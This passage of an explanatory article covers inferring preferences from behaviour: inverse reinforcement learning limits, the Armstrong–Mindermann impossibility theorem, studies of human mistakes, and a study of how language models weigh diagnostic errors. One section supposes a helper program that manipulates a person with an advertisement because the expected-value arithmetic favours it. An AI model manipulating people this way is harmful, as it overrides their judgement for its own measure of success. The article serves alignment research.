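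The difference affects what she does if she becomes more impatient. If γ falls to 0.5, the first Alice values the evening at 5 and takes the taxi. The second values it at 4.5 + 2.5 = 7 and still walks to the bar.

| Data available in unlimited amounts | Changes to the reward function that leave no trace |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
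| How often an agent that varies randomly takes each action | Potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the average |
| Noisy comparisons of complete paths | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and any change to steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of paths | Changes to impossible steps only |

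Comparing parts of a path can distinguish the two Alices. An observer could ask whether she would rather have just the walk to the bar, with no party afterwards, or nothing. This works only if she ignores what the bar might lead to, and people often judge a step partly by where it leads. Random variation in her answers also helps if the observer knows its form, because how often she prefers one path to another shows how much more she likes it, while perfectly consistent answers would show only which she prefers.

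The table also lists moving reward between the possible results of an action. Suppose a slot machine shows cherries or lemons with equal probability, and a player values each pull at 5 on average. She might value cherries at 10 and lemons at 0, or the reverse. As long as the odds stay the same, her behaviour can't show which. If the machine starts showing cherries 90 per cent of the time, a pull becomes worth 9 to her if she values cherries and 1 if she values lemons.

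Even a tiny change to the machine can matter. Values of 1,000 for cherries and −990 for lemons also average 5. If the share of cherries rises to 51 per cent, a pull is worth 24.9 to a player with those values and −14.9 to a player with the two values swapped. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more generally that if an observer learns a reward function in one environment, and actions have even slightly different consequences in another, the function may be as wrong as possible in the new one. This is a worst case, and an observer who knows that nobody feels that strongly about lemons can rule out the most extreme reward functions.

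An observer also doesn't always need to remove the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that if a program will act in the same environment it learned from, most kinds of data are enough to find the best course of action, because all the reward functions that fit the data recommend it. A reader of Armstrong's post asked whether an observer could likewise choose actions that do well across all the remaining explanations of Alice. For example, if every remaining explanation implies that Alice would want a seat in tomorrow's richer game, a friend can save her one without knowing why she called.

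### How uncertainty can help the observer

A more complicated situation sometimes reveals more than a simple one. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of 1 − c. The doctor does best to treat anyone whose probability of a heart attack is at least c.

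If the tests were perfect, every doctor would treat the sick patients and nobody else, and the observer would learn nothing about c. With imperfect tests, doctors who worry more about missing a heart attack will treat patients at lower probabilities. An observer who knows those probabilities can find c by seeing where a doctor starts to treat. To estimate c to within ε, with a chance of error no greater than δ, it is enough to see

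log(2/δ) ÷ (d × ε)

decisions, where d measures how common cases close to the doctor's threshold are. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, d is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, the observer needs about 740.

The method can also allow for some mistakes, such as those of a busy doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which information the doctor uses, the number of decisions needed follows the same formula. If the observer has to work this out, it can still be possible to find c, but the number of decisions needed may grow with the square of the precision, so halving the error would take about four times as many.

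For Alice, this suggests watching hands in which her chance of winning varies. A money-seeker will start calling once that chance rises above 1/3, and a Bob-seeker will stop. But Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the probabilities the decision-maker is using, and Alice's observer doesn't. They also assume that people prefer being right to being wrong, which rules out a Bob-seeker who is trying to lose.

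*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) finds that when an agent's beliefs are unknown, choices under uncertainty barely separate beliefs from utilities in samples of a realistic size. Expected utility multiplies the two, so a higher probability can offset a lower utility. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) reaches a more positive result for an observer who knows how often someone picks each option from every possible pair. Some of those options pay the same whatever happens, so choices between them reveal utilities even if beliefs are unknown. The remaining choices then reveal how the person's beliefs vary. This second result depends on the options with fixed payoffs, which no record of poker hands would contain.

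Other results depend on how many kinds of agent the observer considers. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who decide how much attention to pay before choosing. If the observer doesn't know what they believed beforehand, the observer can still identify part of their utility function, but only some features of the rest. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) studies choices between lotteries. If everyone maximises expected utility, the choice frequencies reveal exactly how preferences vary between people. This is not true in general once the observer allows for a wider range of attitudes to risk, though it remains true if the only addition is a particular kind of aversion to disappointment. So Armstrong is right that admitting more motives can undo an identification, although some additions leave it intact.

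### How more data can increase confidence in the wrong answer

An observer can shorten the list of things Alice might want by assuming something about how she decides. If that assumption is wrong, more data can make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose Alice wants to lose and judges her chances from Bob's manner, which makes her think she is behind. She calls about 73 times in a hundred. The observer wrongly assumes that she counts cards and thinks she is ahead. On that assumption, a player who wanted money would call 73 times in a hundred, and one who wanted Bob to win would call 27 times. Each call therefore multiplies the observer's odds that Alice wants money by 2.7, and each fold divides them by 2.7. Starting from even odds, they reach more than 50 to 1 after seven calls and three folds, and nearly 3,000 to 1 after fourteen calls and six folds.

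The observer would see no warning in the record, because Alice calls exactly as often as the model predicts for a money-seeker. An error about which options she had can have the same effect, but in that case the number of evenings she went home alone was a clue.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One program estimated how much she cared about the task by assuming she was rational apart from random slips. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring, because a rational person who cared would have done the task on the first day. When she finally did it, the program attributed her whole record to random slips, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started. A program that allowed for procrastination never assigned a high probability to her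 not caring.

A model that predicts behaviour well may still be wrong about what the person wants. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the real goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it could easily do worse. The first model's mistake becomes obvious only if a short cut appears, because it will predict that the person keeps working instead of taking it.

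Skalse and Abate have since determined which errors the usual models can tolerate. If the observer assumes that people always choose the best action, no departure from that assumption is safe. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann choice rule can be wrong about β, the number that measures how reliably people pick the better option, and still rank all policies correctly, but no other error is safe by that standard. If the observer needs to identify only the best policies, it is enough that people take the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. But even a slight error about how people discount the future, or about what their actions lead to, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward function.

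*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the more reassuring part of this. It proposes a method that chooses which environments to observe an expert in, and considers what happens if the expert doesn't act quite as the method assumes. If the expert acts as though it had a slightly different reward function, the one the method learns will work about as well in new environments as the expert would. If the method is wrong only about how much the expert's choices vary, the loss grows with the square of the error, so small errors cause very little loss.

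Researchers disagree about how worrying the worst cases are. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan found conditions under which the error in the inferred reward stays in proportion to the error in the model of behaviour. Skalse and Abate object that one of those conditions is hard to interpret and that nobody has shown it usually holds. They also object that the result assumes one reward function fits the data better than all others, which is rarely true. However, Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors but better models led to smaller ones. These experiments suggest that improving the model is worthwhile, even though no theorem guarantees that a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct answer.

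Recent theoretical work gives little reason to expect that the data will correct a wrong model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that an estimate based on the wrong model of decision-making is still well defined, so the calculation will settle on an answer, but that answer need not be the agent's actual reward function. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives an example of a learner choosing between explanations that fit equally well. She ends up blaming her circumstances if the model is correct, but herself if it contains an error, however small. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead trains a program to learn from data how behaviour relates to rewards, rather than assuming the relationship.

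Varying the situation can expose many of these mistakes. If the observer wrongly thinks that Alice counts cards, watching her play a few hands against someone with a different manner might show that she doesn't. But Steinhardt and Evans describe a case in which even an unlimited variety of situations would not help. A man smokes, and would go on smoking even if a treatment could reliably cure his addiction, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. A program that infers he values smoking will predict his behaviour correctly across situations. Most people who knew him might still say that he doesn't value it, because of what they know about addiction, even though the program's predictions were correct.

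## When the agent may be irrational: the impossibility theorem and the ways around it

The program and the people who know the smoker disagree only about how to divide his behaviour into what he wants and the mistakes he makes in pursuing it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that people could disagree in this way about anyone, and that no amount of observation would settle it.

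### Every motive fits every pattern of behaviour

They describe a person with two components. One is a reward function R, with numbers between −1 and 1. The other is a planner p, which turns that reward function into a policy π and covers everything about how the person thinks, including false beliefs, forgetfulness and a weakness for temptation. In symbols,

p(R) = π.

The observer has to infer p and R from the policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer would add no information.

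Their theorem is that for every reward function R and every policy π, some planner turns R into π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. This planner produces π whether the agent loves money, loves Bob or hates both, so the policy doesn't rule out any reward function. It rules out only the planners that don't produce π from any reward function.

The problem remains even without a planner that ignores what the person wants, which may seem contrived. Suppose Alice has glimpsed Bob's cards and knows that she is ahead. Earlier, the observer could infer her motive from her action in this case, but only by assuming that her action serves her motive. With two motives and two actions, there are four possible planners.

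| Alice's planner | If she wants money | If she wants Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Does what serves her | Calls | Folds |
| Does the opposite | Folds | Calls |
| Always calls | Calls | Calls |
| Always folds | Folds | Folds |

If Alice calls, two of the four planners are consistent with her loving money and two with her loving Bob. An observer who thought all four equally likely would learn nothing about her motive. The same is true however many situations the policy covers. If there are m possible policies, exactly 1/m of the planners turn any given reward function into the observed policy, so that policy is equally likely under every reward function.

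If the observer thinks Alice is nine times as likely to do what serves her as to do the opposite, and rules out the other two planners, her call makes the odds 9 to 1 that she wants money. Those odds come entirely from the assumption about her planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. It determines what counts as a preference or a mistake, and observation can't supply it. They compare it to David Hume's argument that we can't get from facts about what is to a conclusion about what ought to be without adding a further premise.

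This problem goes beyond the ambiguities that remain when an agent is rational. Amin and Singh could remove most of those by moving the walls of a maze and watching where the agent went. Here, the policy already includes what Alice would do in every maze, so moving the walls would add no information.

### What someone trying to help her risks

Suppose a friend wants to act on Alice's behalf, and knows her policy but assumes nothing about her planner. The friend's regret is how far the chosen plan falls short of the best possible one. A result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 implies that, whatever plan the friend chooses, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible for any plan under any reward function.

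To see why, take the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst plans, and say those plans are worth 100 and 0 and the friend's plan is worth x. If this reward function is Alice's, the friend's regret is 100 − x. If she wants the exact opposite, the worst plan becomes the best one and the regret is x. The two regrets add up to 100, so at least one is 50 or more.

The bound applies to the worst case. A friend who is 90 per cent sure that Alice wants money can do much better than the bound on average, but can't have got that confidence from her behaviour alone.

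The ambiguity can also give a program designed to help people an incentive to manipulate them. Suppose it shows someone a manipulative advertisement and she buys the product. She may now want the product and be acting rationally, or the advertisement may have overridden her judgement without changing what she really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both descriptions can predict the same behaviour.

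Suppose the program assigns a 99 per cent probability to the view that induced wants don't count. If it leaves her alone, she will get 50 units of what she really wants. If it makes her crave something very easy to provide, she will get 100 units of that and 49.9 of what she really wants. The expected value of manipulating her is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.9 = 50.4, slightly more than 50, so the program does it.

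### Why simplicity doesn't help

Machine-learning researchers often meet theorems showing that learning is impossible without assumptions. They usually get around them by assuming that simple explanations are more likely than complicated ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Here the principle does not rule out absurd explanations, although it seems a natural way to get rid of perverse planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out in full, and three absurd explanations are among the simplest by this measure.

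| Planner | Reward function | The resulting Alice | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward function and always produces π | Zero for everything | Wants nothing and acts from habit | Nothing makes any difference to her |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π prescribes, 0 for anything else | Wants only to do what she does | Let her carry on exactly as she is |
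| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π prescribes, 0 for anything else | Hates everything she does and always does it | Stop her doing whatever she was about to do |

To see why the absurd explanations are so simple, suppose the shortest program for Alice's policy is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit her will generate that policy when we apply the planner to the reward function. Say the instruction to do so takes 100 bits. Then no explanation can be shorter than 999,900 bits, because otherwise we could use it to write the policy in under a million. Each absurd explanation consists of the policy plus a short instruction such as "ignore the reward function". If that instruction also takes 100 bits, each absurd explanation is at most 1,000,100 bits long, so it is at most 200 bits longer than the shortest possible explanation.

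A fourth explanation is harder to dismiss because it copies the true one. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then does what p would do. If we reverse the reward function as well, the two reversals cancel out:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Suppose Alice wants to win money and plays fairly well, with a few human weaknesses. She would behave identically if she wanted to lose money but reliably did the opposite of what she wanted, with the same weaknesses. The second description is at most a few bits longer than the first, and may be shorter, because a planner that minimises reward is as easy to write as one that maximises it.

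Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the absurd explanations are also quick to run. Requiring a simple planner still allows the two absurd explanations whose planners look only at immediate reward, and requiring a simple reward function still allows the one whose reward is zero everywhere. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complicated would rule out all three, but one could then split Alice's situations into two groups and use a different absurd explanation for each.

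### What they proved and what they only argued

The proofs about the absurd explanations and the reversed one assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which the necessary instructions are short. Somebody could invent a language in which the true explanation of Alice is a single character, making it by far the simplest explanation in that language. The lack of an agreed definition of "reasonable" is a weak objection to the proofs, because the instructions they need are short in ordinary languages.

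Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable explanation, meaning one that agrees with human judgement about what people want and where they go wrong, is more complicated than the absurd ones. They give three arguments for this but have not proved it.

The first is that human biases are intricate. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation of a person would have to include how strong this effect is for each kind of purchase, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The paper also argues that judgements about rationality vary too much to follow from the policy alone. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people who hear an argument about what is rational sometimes change their minds. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked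 for a simple way to get from behaviour to values, and haven't found one.

The argument from intricacy is incomplete, because a person's policy is intricate too. Perhaps people have something like goals and biases, and the shortest program for a person's policy computes it from those goals and biases. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, because they contain the policy and so contain the reasonable explanation too. A critic who raised this possibility also drew a comparison with physics, where one could "explain" the universe with laws that do nothing and a starting point that lists every event in history. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature.

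Armstrong answers that a reasonable explanation contains information the policy lacks about which of Alice's actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. In the absurd explanations this information is trivial, because she is either never mistaken or always equally mistaken. If there is no short way to calculate her mistakes from her policy, the reasonable explanation has to include them and will be longer than the absurd ones. This is a good answer if no short way exists, but so far the main evidence for that is that nobody has found one.

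The reversed explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the simplest explanation of Alice's behaviour were true, the reversed explanation would be almost as simple, and an assistant who acted on the reversed one would do her the most harm.

### An Alice who loves Bob and always plays for money

Readers objected that the poker example shows much less than the theorem does. They argued that one call may not reveal whether Alice wants money or Bob, but that her motive would surely show somewhere in her other behaviour, such as how she reacts when Bob flirts with her, what she tells her closest friends or what she does after glimpsing his cards.

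Armstrong accepts this in his discussion of a "non-human Alice" in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. Human money-seekers and human Bob-seekers behave differently, and we can usually tell them apart. But the theorem also allows for an Alice who loves Bob and behaves like a money-seeker in every situation. She takes his chips when she sees that his cards are weak, tells her best friend that he bores her, and leaves for the richer game without missing him. We would say she doesn't love him, because we know how people in love behave. Armstrong calls her a perfectly plausible agent who isn't human as we understand the word.

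We therefore succeed in reading other people because we share assumptions about what people are like. We tend to agree, for example, about when someone is angry, and that being drunk makes people less rational. These assumptions limit how sure evidence can make us. Suppose the observer starts with even odds, and thinks that one Bob-seeker in a thousand has a planner that makes her act exactly like a money-seeker. No record of Alice's behaviour, however long, can then make it more than 1,000 to 1 that she wants money. An observer who rules out such planners doesn't face this limit, but can't use the record to justify ruling them out.

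In *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* (2022), Armstrong imagines an alien who studies people without sharing our assumptions. She notices that what people say in public, when they feel strong emotion, often differs from what they say in private, when they are calm. On her planet the public, emotional statements are the honest ones, and she assumes that ours are too. She finds plenty of support for this. For example, people praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they also go out of their way to serve them, so the praise seems to match their behaviour better.

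If we correct her calmly and in private, she will discount what we say for that very reason. If we shout it in public, she will hear other people shouting the opposite, and may notice that our outburst is rather forced.

A reader suggested that the alien could test her theory on facts that people have a motive to lie about, by checking whether their public or private statements were more often true. This would give her evidence about honesty, though people might lie about values in different settings from those in which they lie about facts. Another reader doubted that the calm statements are the honest ones even for humans, because people sometimes use strong emotion to say what they would otherwise hold back. If so, the alien is partly right, and our shared assumptions are less uniform than they appear in the story.

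### Are the assumptions any easier to learn?

Armstrong calls learning human values "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He proposes identifying the assumptions people already use to interpret one another and giving them to the program. Commenters on the post about the non-human Alice asked why these assumptions should be easier to learn than the values themselves.

One answer in the discussion is that learning how people work out each other's values would be more useful than learning what Alice values, because a program could apply that knowledge to anyone. People's judgements about each other's values may also partly define those values. On this view, there is no separate fact about what Alice values for a program to discover, though there are facts about how people interpret her.

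A commenter replied that this might save work without making the problem easier in principle. Suppose I think you want one thing, but would realise after more thought that you want another. A program that copies my present judgement will be wrong about what you want. To correct me, it has to know how my judgement goes wrong, which requires separating what I am trying to do from my mistakes. That is the original problem. Armstrong asked what it means for you to "actually" want the other thing. The commenter suggested, as a rough definition, that it is what I would conclude with plenty of time and information.

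Armstrong eventually conceded that people's assumptions are no easier to extract than their momentary preferences, but he thinks both can be found. By a momentary preference, he means a mental model of a real or imagined situation, together with a label that marks some outcomes in it as better than others. Alice has such a preference if she pictures Bob laughing at the bar and the picture strikes her as good. This approach escapes the theorem because it depends on what happens in her head as well as on what she does. It also needs the normative assumption that such labels correspond to what she wants.

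The commenter still saw several difficulties. If I am thinking about what you want, my brain contains a model of you, including your labels, and a program would have to avoid mistaking your labels for mine. A program might also apply my labels to situations so strange that the labels no longer make sense. And neuroscientists can't yet read such models from a brain. Even so, the commenter said this seemed the most promising approach to learning values.

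Neither disputes that some assumption has to come from outside the data. They disagree about how much work it would take to specify one, which the theorem doesn't establish. One sentence might exclude the Alice who always does the opposite of what she wants, but describing every ordinary human weakness might take volumes.

Armstrong lists some possible assumptions in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*. One is that regret indicates a gap between what people expected and what they got. Another is that people tell the truth about themselves in certain settings. He suggests that a sober, relaxed person confiding in a computer is more likely to be honest than a worker with an insecure job speaking in front of the whole office.

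If Alice calls, loses and is upset, the assumption about regret favours the view that she wanted to win. But her reaction is part of her policy, and a strange enough planner could produce it in someone who had just got what she wanted. Her reaction is evidence only because we assume people don't work that way. We use the same kind of knowledge about people to decide which settings make them honest.

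### Programs that expect human mistakes

An observer can put assumptions like these to work by listing the mistakes that people commonly make and letting a program consider only those. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built such a program. It allows for random slips, false beliefs and a kind of impatience called hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is d days away counts for only

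1 ÷ (1 + kd)

of its full value, where k measures how impatient the person is. If k is 1, then 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 55 dollars today, so the person would rather have 100 dollars now. But 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 3.23, and 110 dollars in 31 days is worth 3.44, so from a distance the person prefers to wait. On the thirtieth day, they will change their mind.

The program also distinguishes between people who expect this change of mind and people who don't. In one example, a man sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another branch of the same shop was closer to where he started. If he had wanted a doughnut all along, he would have gone to the closer branch, and if he could resist doughnuts, he would have reached the café. The program infers that he either acts very erratically or failed to foresee the temptation. If he failed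 to foresee it, he must like the café more than the doughnut shop, but not by enough to walk past.

Someone who foresees the temptation may take a longer route to the café. But if that route also passes a closed noodle shop, they may instead have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The program keeps both explanations and works out how they depend on the person's beliefs. The more certain the person was that the shop was open, the better a liking for noodles explains the detour.

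Evans and colleagues then compared the program's conclusions with those of people. In one test, the person ate at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program calculated a 59 per cent probability that they preferred the café, while a version that didn't allow for impatience inferred that they preferred doughnuts. Of 50 human judges, 54 per cent chose the café, which is close enough to half that random guessing could have produced it.

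The other tests are more convincing. In one, 120 people saw the walker make two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then rated possible explanations for the two walks. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation and avoiding it. Another 71 people, who had not seen the earlier trips, wrote their own explanations, and hardly any fell outside the types the program could represent. The program's three best explanations of each walk matched theirs, and both ranked temptation as less likely than a false belief or a liking for a particular place.

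This is evidence that a program can use some of the same assumptions we do about how people go wrong. It isn't independent evidence that the assumptions are true, since the program passes the test by agreeing with human judges. Evans and colleagues recognise this and make finding a different standard a priority. Their program also avoids the theorem only by leaving out most planners. Its hypotheses don't include a walker who hates doughnuts and always does the opposite of what he wants, so it couldn't identify such a walker from any walk.

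### Asking people which of their choices are mistakes

An observer can let people decide for themselves what counts as a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, showed people six rules that economists expect rational choices to follow. One is transitivity: someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. Participants could make a later choice between lotteries themselves or let a rule make it for them, with real money at stake. About 85 per cent wanted each rule to choose. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered an opposite version of each rule, such as choosing C over A in the case above, to check that people weren't just agreeing with anything they were offered. Only about 10 per cent wanted those.

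Participants then chose between lotteries, and often broke the rules they had picked. Those who wanted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time and those who didn't want it broke it 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then showed participants each conflict between a rule and their choices, and let them change the choices, drop the rule or leave everything as it was.

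| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Make the same choice every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

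(In the remaining cases, people changed both or made new choices that still broke the rule.)

When people resolved a conflict between a rule and their choices by changing only one of them, they mostly kept the rule and changed the choices. With the opposite rules, they more often dropped the rule. This suggests that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. An observer who took every choice to show what people want would have misread them.

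But the results aren't a complete list of people's mistakes. The rule about taking the better lottery was the most popular of the six, yet people left almost half of their conflicts with it unresolved, perhaps because they didn't understand the explanation or were tired. Nielsen and Rehbeck also chose lotteries that were likely to produce conflicts, so the percentages don't show how often people make mistakes in ordinary life. In an online version with 500 people, those who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to bring their choices into line with the rule. Some people may have deferred to the rule, so we can't assume that every revision came from deeper thought.

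Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that the revised choices are closer to what people want, since people had more information when they made them. This assumption is sensible but normative. Alice's endorsements and revisions are part of her policy, so the theorem covers them too. Most of the rules also concern only whether her choices are consistent with each other. If Alice wanted to lose money, she could still follow five of the six rules and would break only the one that treats larger prizes as better.

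Similarly, Köszegi and Rabin's bets can expose a false belief only if the observer assumes that the person is betting to win.

### Looking inside the agent

The theorem applies to an observer who knows only what the agent does. Two agents can do the same thing for different reasons, so an observer who can also see how they reach their decisions might tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with two short poker programs.

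| | Money program | Love program |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates the chance of winning from | Alice's cards and the cards on the table | Bob's behaviour |
| Calls if the estimate is | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| In this hand | Estimates 0.98 and calls | Estimates 0.2 and calls |

The estimates are the ones used earlier for Alice's two ways of judging Bob. An observer who sees only the call can't tell which program is running, but one who reads the code will naturally conclude that the money program is trying to win and the love program is trying to lose. The programs would behave differently against a nervous Bob with the same cards, so watching more hands could also tell them apart.

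Armstrong and Mindermann warn that reading the code works only if names like "chance of winning" mean what they seem to mean. Renaming the love program's estimate "chance of losing" would reverse Alice's apparent motive without changing how the program plays any hand. The program would now seem to describe an Alice who wants the money, thinks a confident Bob is probably bluffing, and calls whenever her chance of losing is below one half.

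An observer can test what the estimate means by comparing it with the cards, just as they can with the estimates Alice gives aloud. If it usually rises when she has the better hand, it probably measures her chance of winning. Similarly, if part of an artificial neural network responds to photographs of dogs, including kinds of dog that were not in its training data, it is reasonable to associate that part with dogs.

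This resolves the ambiguity between belief and motive in the original hand. If the estimate tracks Alice's chance of winning and she calls when it is high, she is either trying to win or doing the opposite of what she wants. Inspecting the code can't exclude the second possibility, because the code would look the same in both cases. The observer still has to assume that the final step, from estimate to action, serves her aims.

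In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong extends the argument to whole minds. He distinguishes three things an observer might know about an agent: what it does in every situation, how its internal parts work and connect, and what those parts mean. Many internal designs can produce the same behaviour, and he thinks simplicity is a good way to choose between them but a bad way to decide what the parts mean.

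A diagram of an agent's mind might show three boxes for beliefs, preferences and an action selector, with information flowing from the first two into the third. If beliefs and preferences are connected to everything else in the same way, we can swap their labels and the diagram looks just as good. We can also enlarge the action selector until it contains almost the whole mind and the other two boxes only pass information along. That diagram is simpler because we no longer need to specify the boundaries between the parts, but it very nearly describes the absurd Alice who wants nothing and acts from habit. If we enlarge the preferences box instead, we get the Alice who wants only to do what she does.

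Armstrong's remedy is to add requirements that part of an agent must meet before it is called a preference. For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, and a sudden change in them should usually come with some personal upheaval. Each requirement rules out some ways of labelling the parts. He leaves open whether a few requirements would be enough, or whether beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled in the brain that even many examples couldn't separate them.

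The brain may also contain no such part. A reader suggested that we might calculate preferences from many features of an agent, using a formula that exists only in our heads. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, though he thinks some interpretations may turn out to be more natural than others. Another reader gave a reason to expect this. In ice hockey the teams change ends after the first period, and anyone who knows that each team wants to score can predict that they will now shoot the other way. Representing what each team wants should also help a program predict the game, even if nobody has given it information about how people think.

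Armstrong argues that even a simulation of every particle in someone's brain would not be enough to reveal what that person wants, because somebody still has to specify which interpretation of the particles to use. He was replying to readers of the post about the alien, one of whom argued that it must be enough, since people know their own preferences and that information is in the brain. But he thinks access to the brain would probably reduce how much we have to specify. We could label one region as dealing with pleasure and another as retrieving memories, and the program could work out more of the rest.

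## Language models as the agent

Language models are programs that produce text. Developers train them to predict how existing writing continues, then to behave as helpful assistants. Anyone who has a model's files can copy it exactly, restart it from the same point and read every number inside it, whereas nobody can copy a human brain particle by particle. People now let language models make decisions, so researchers have begun to ask what the models prefer. As with Alice, the evidence is their choices, their past behaviour and their answers to questions.

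Some of the earlier difficulties disappear with language models. Armstrong worried that asking someone about a small violin would change their later answers. A model can start each conversation with no memory of the others, so a researcher can ask about the violin a thousand times and change one word each time. But a model may have no stable preferences to find, and developers also train models on what to say about themselves, which makes the models' answers harder to interpret than Alice's.

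### The costs behind a diagnosis

A hospital that uses a model to help with diagnosis will want to know how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. The model's decisions alone can't show this. If it rarely diagnoses heart disease, it may give little weight to missed cases, or it may estimate that few patients have the disease. To distinguish these explanations, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave a model a patient's details and asked how likely the disease was. Separately, they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision.

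Let p be the probability the model states, F the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of missing the disease and D the cost of deferring. The expected costs are

diagnosing the disease: (1 − p) × F

ruling it out: p × M

deferring: D.

Yamin and colleagues assumed the Boltzmann choice rule, with costs in place of rewards, and found the values of F, M and D that made the model's actual decisions most likely. Only the ratios between these costs can be interpreted, because doubling all three has the same effect as doubling the model's sensitivity to differences in cost.

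Suppose F is 1, M is 4 and D is 0.5. The model should rule out the disease when p is below 0.125, diagnose it when p is above 0.5, and defer in between. If M were 20, it should rule out the disease only when p is below 0.025. Its decisions about low-risk patients therefore show how much weight it gives to missing a case, as long as it acts on the probabilities it states.

The models were GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning settings), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Two of the four tasks used public patient data on heart disease and diabetes, and the other two used simulated cases of fever and crying in children, with probabilities that clinicians had specified. The researchers also asked each model what costs it would use. The table gives the percentage of decisions that were the lowest-cost option under each set of costs.

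| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when the prompt included its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models were poor at reporting how they weighed missed diseases against false alarms in their decisions. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's reports matched its decisions less often than picking one of the three options at random would have. All the models exaggerated how much worse it was to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general made little difference for GPT-5 with high reasoning, helped two of the others slightly and made DeepSeek-R1 worse.

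The comparison favours the fitted costs because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match those decisions. Also, the models sometimes deferred in almost every case. A very low value of D will then match nearly all the decisions, so a high percentage doesn't show that the model was weighing one error against another.

The last column shows what happened when the prompt for the decision included the probability the model had stated in a separate conversation. The models deferred less, and the fitted costs changed substantially. The addition shouldn't affect a rational agent, because it only repeats what the agent already believes.

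Yamin and colleagues then gave the models the true probabilities and tried to predict how much their decisions would improve. Predictions based on the assumption that only the models' beliefs would change correlated at −0.26 with the actual improvements. When the predictions also used error weights fitted to the new decisions, the correlation was 0.75. The second set had an advantage because it drew on the new decisions, but the failure of the first is good evidence that the prompt changed how the models weighed errors as well as what they believed.

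These estimates depend on whether the stated probabilities are the models' real beliefs. Adding random errors of about 10 per cent to the probabilities changed the typical cost ratio by 2.5 per cent at most. Consistent errors would matter more. If a model stated twice the probability it acted on for low-risk patients, the estimated weight it gave to a missed disease, relative to deferring, would be half the true weight. The researchers checked for one kind of consistent error by asking for probabilities after telling the model which costs to use, and the results were very similar.

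Telling a model which costs to use in its decisions only partly worked. The fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction, but some moved too little, some too far, and some the wrong way. A hospital can't assume that a model will adopt the priorities in its instructions, and can't find out whether it has by asking it.

### From pairwise choices to a utility function

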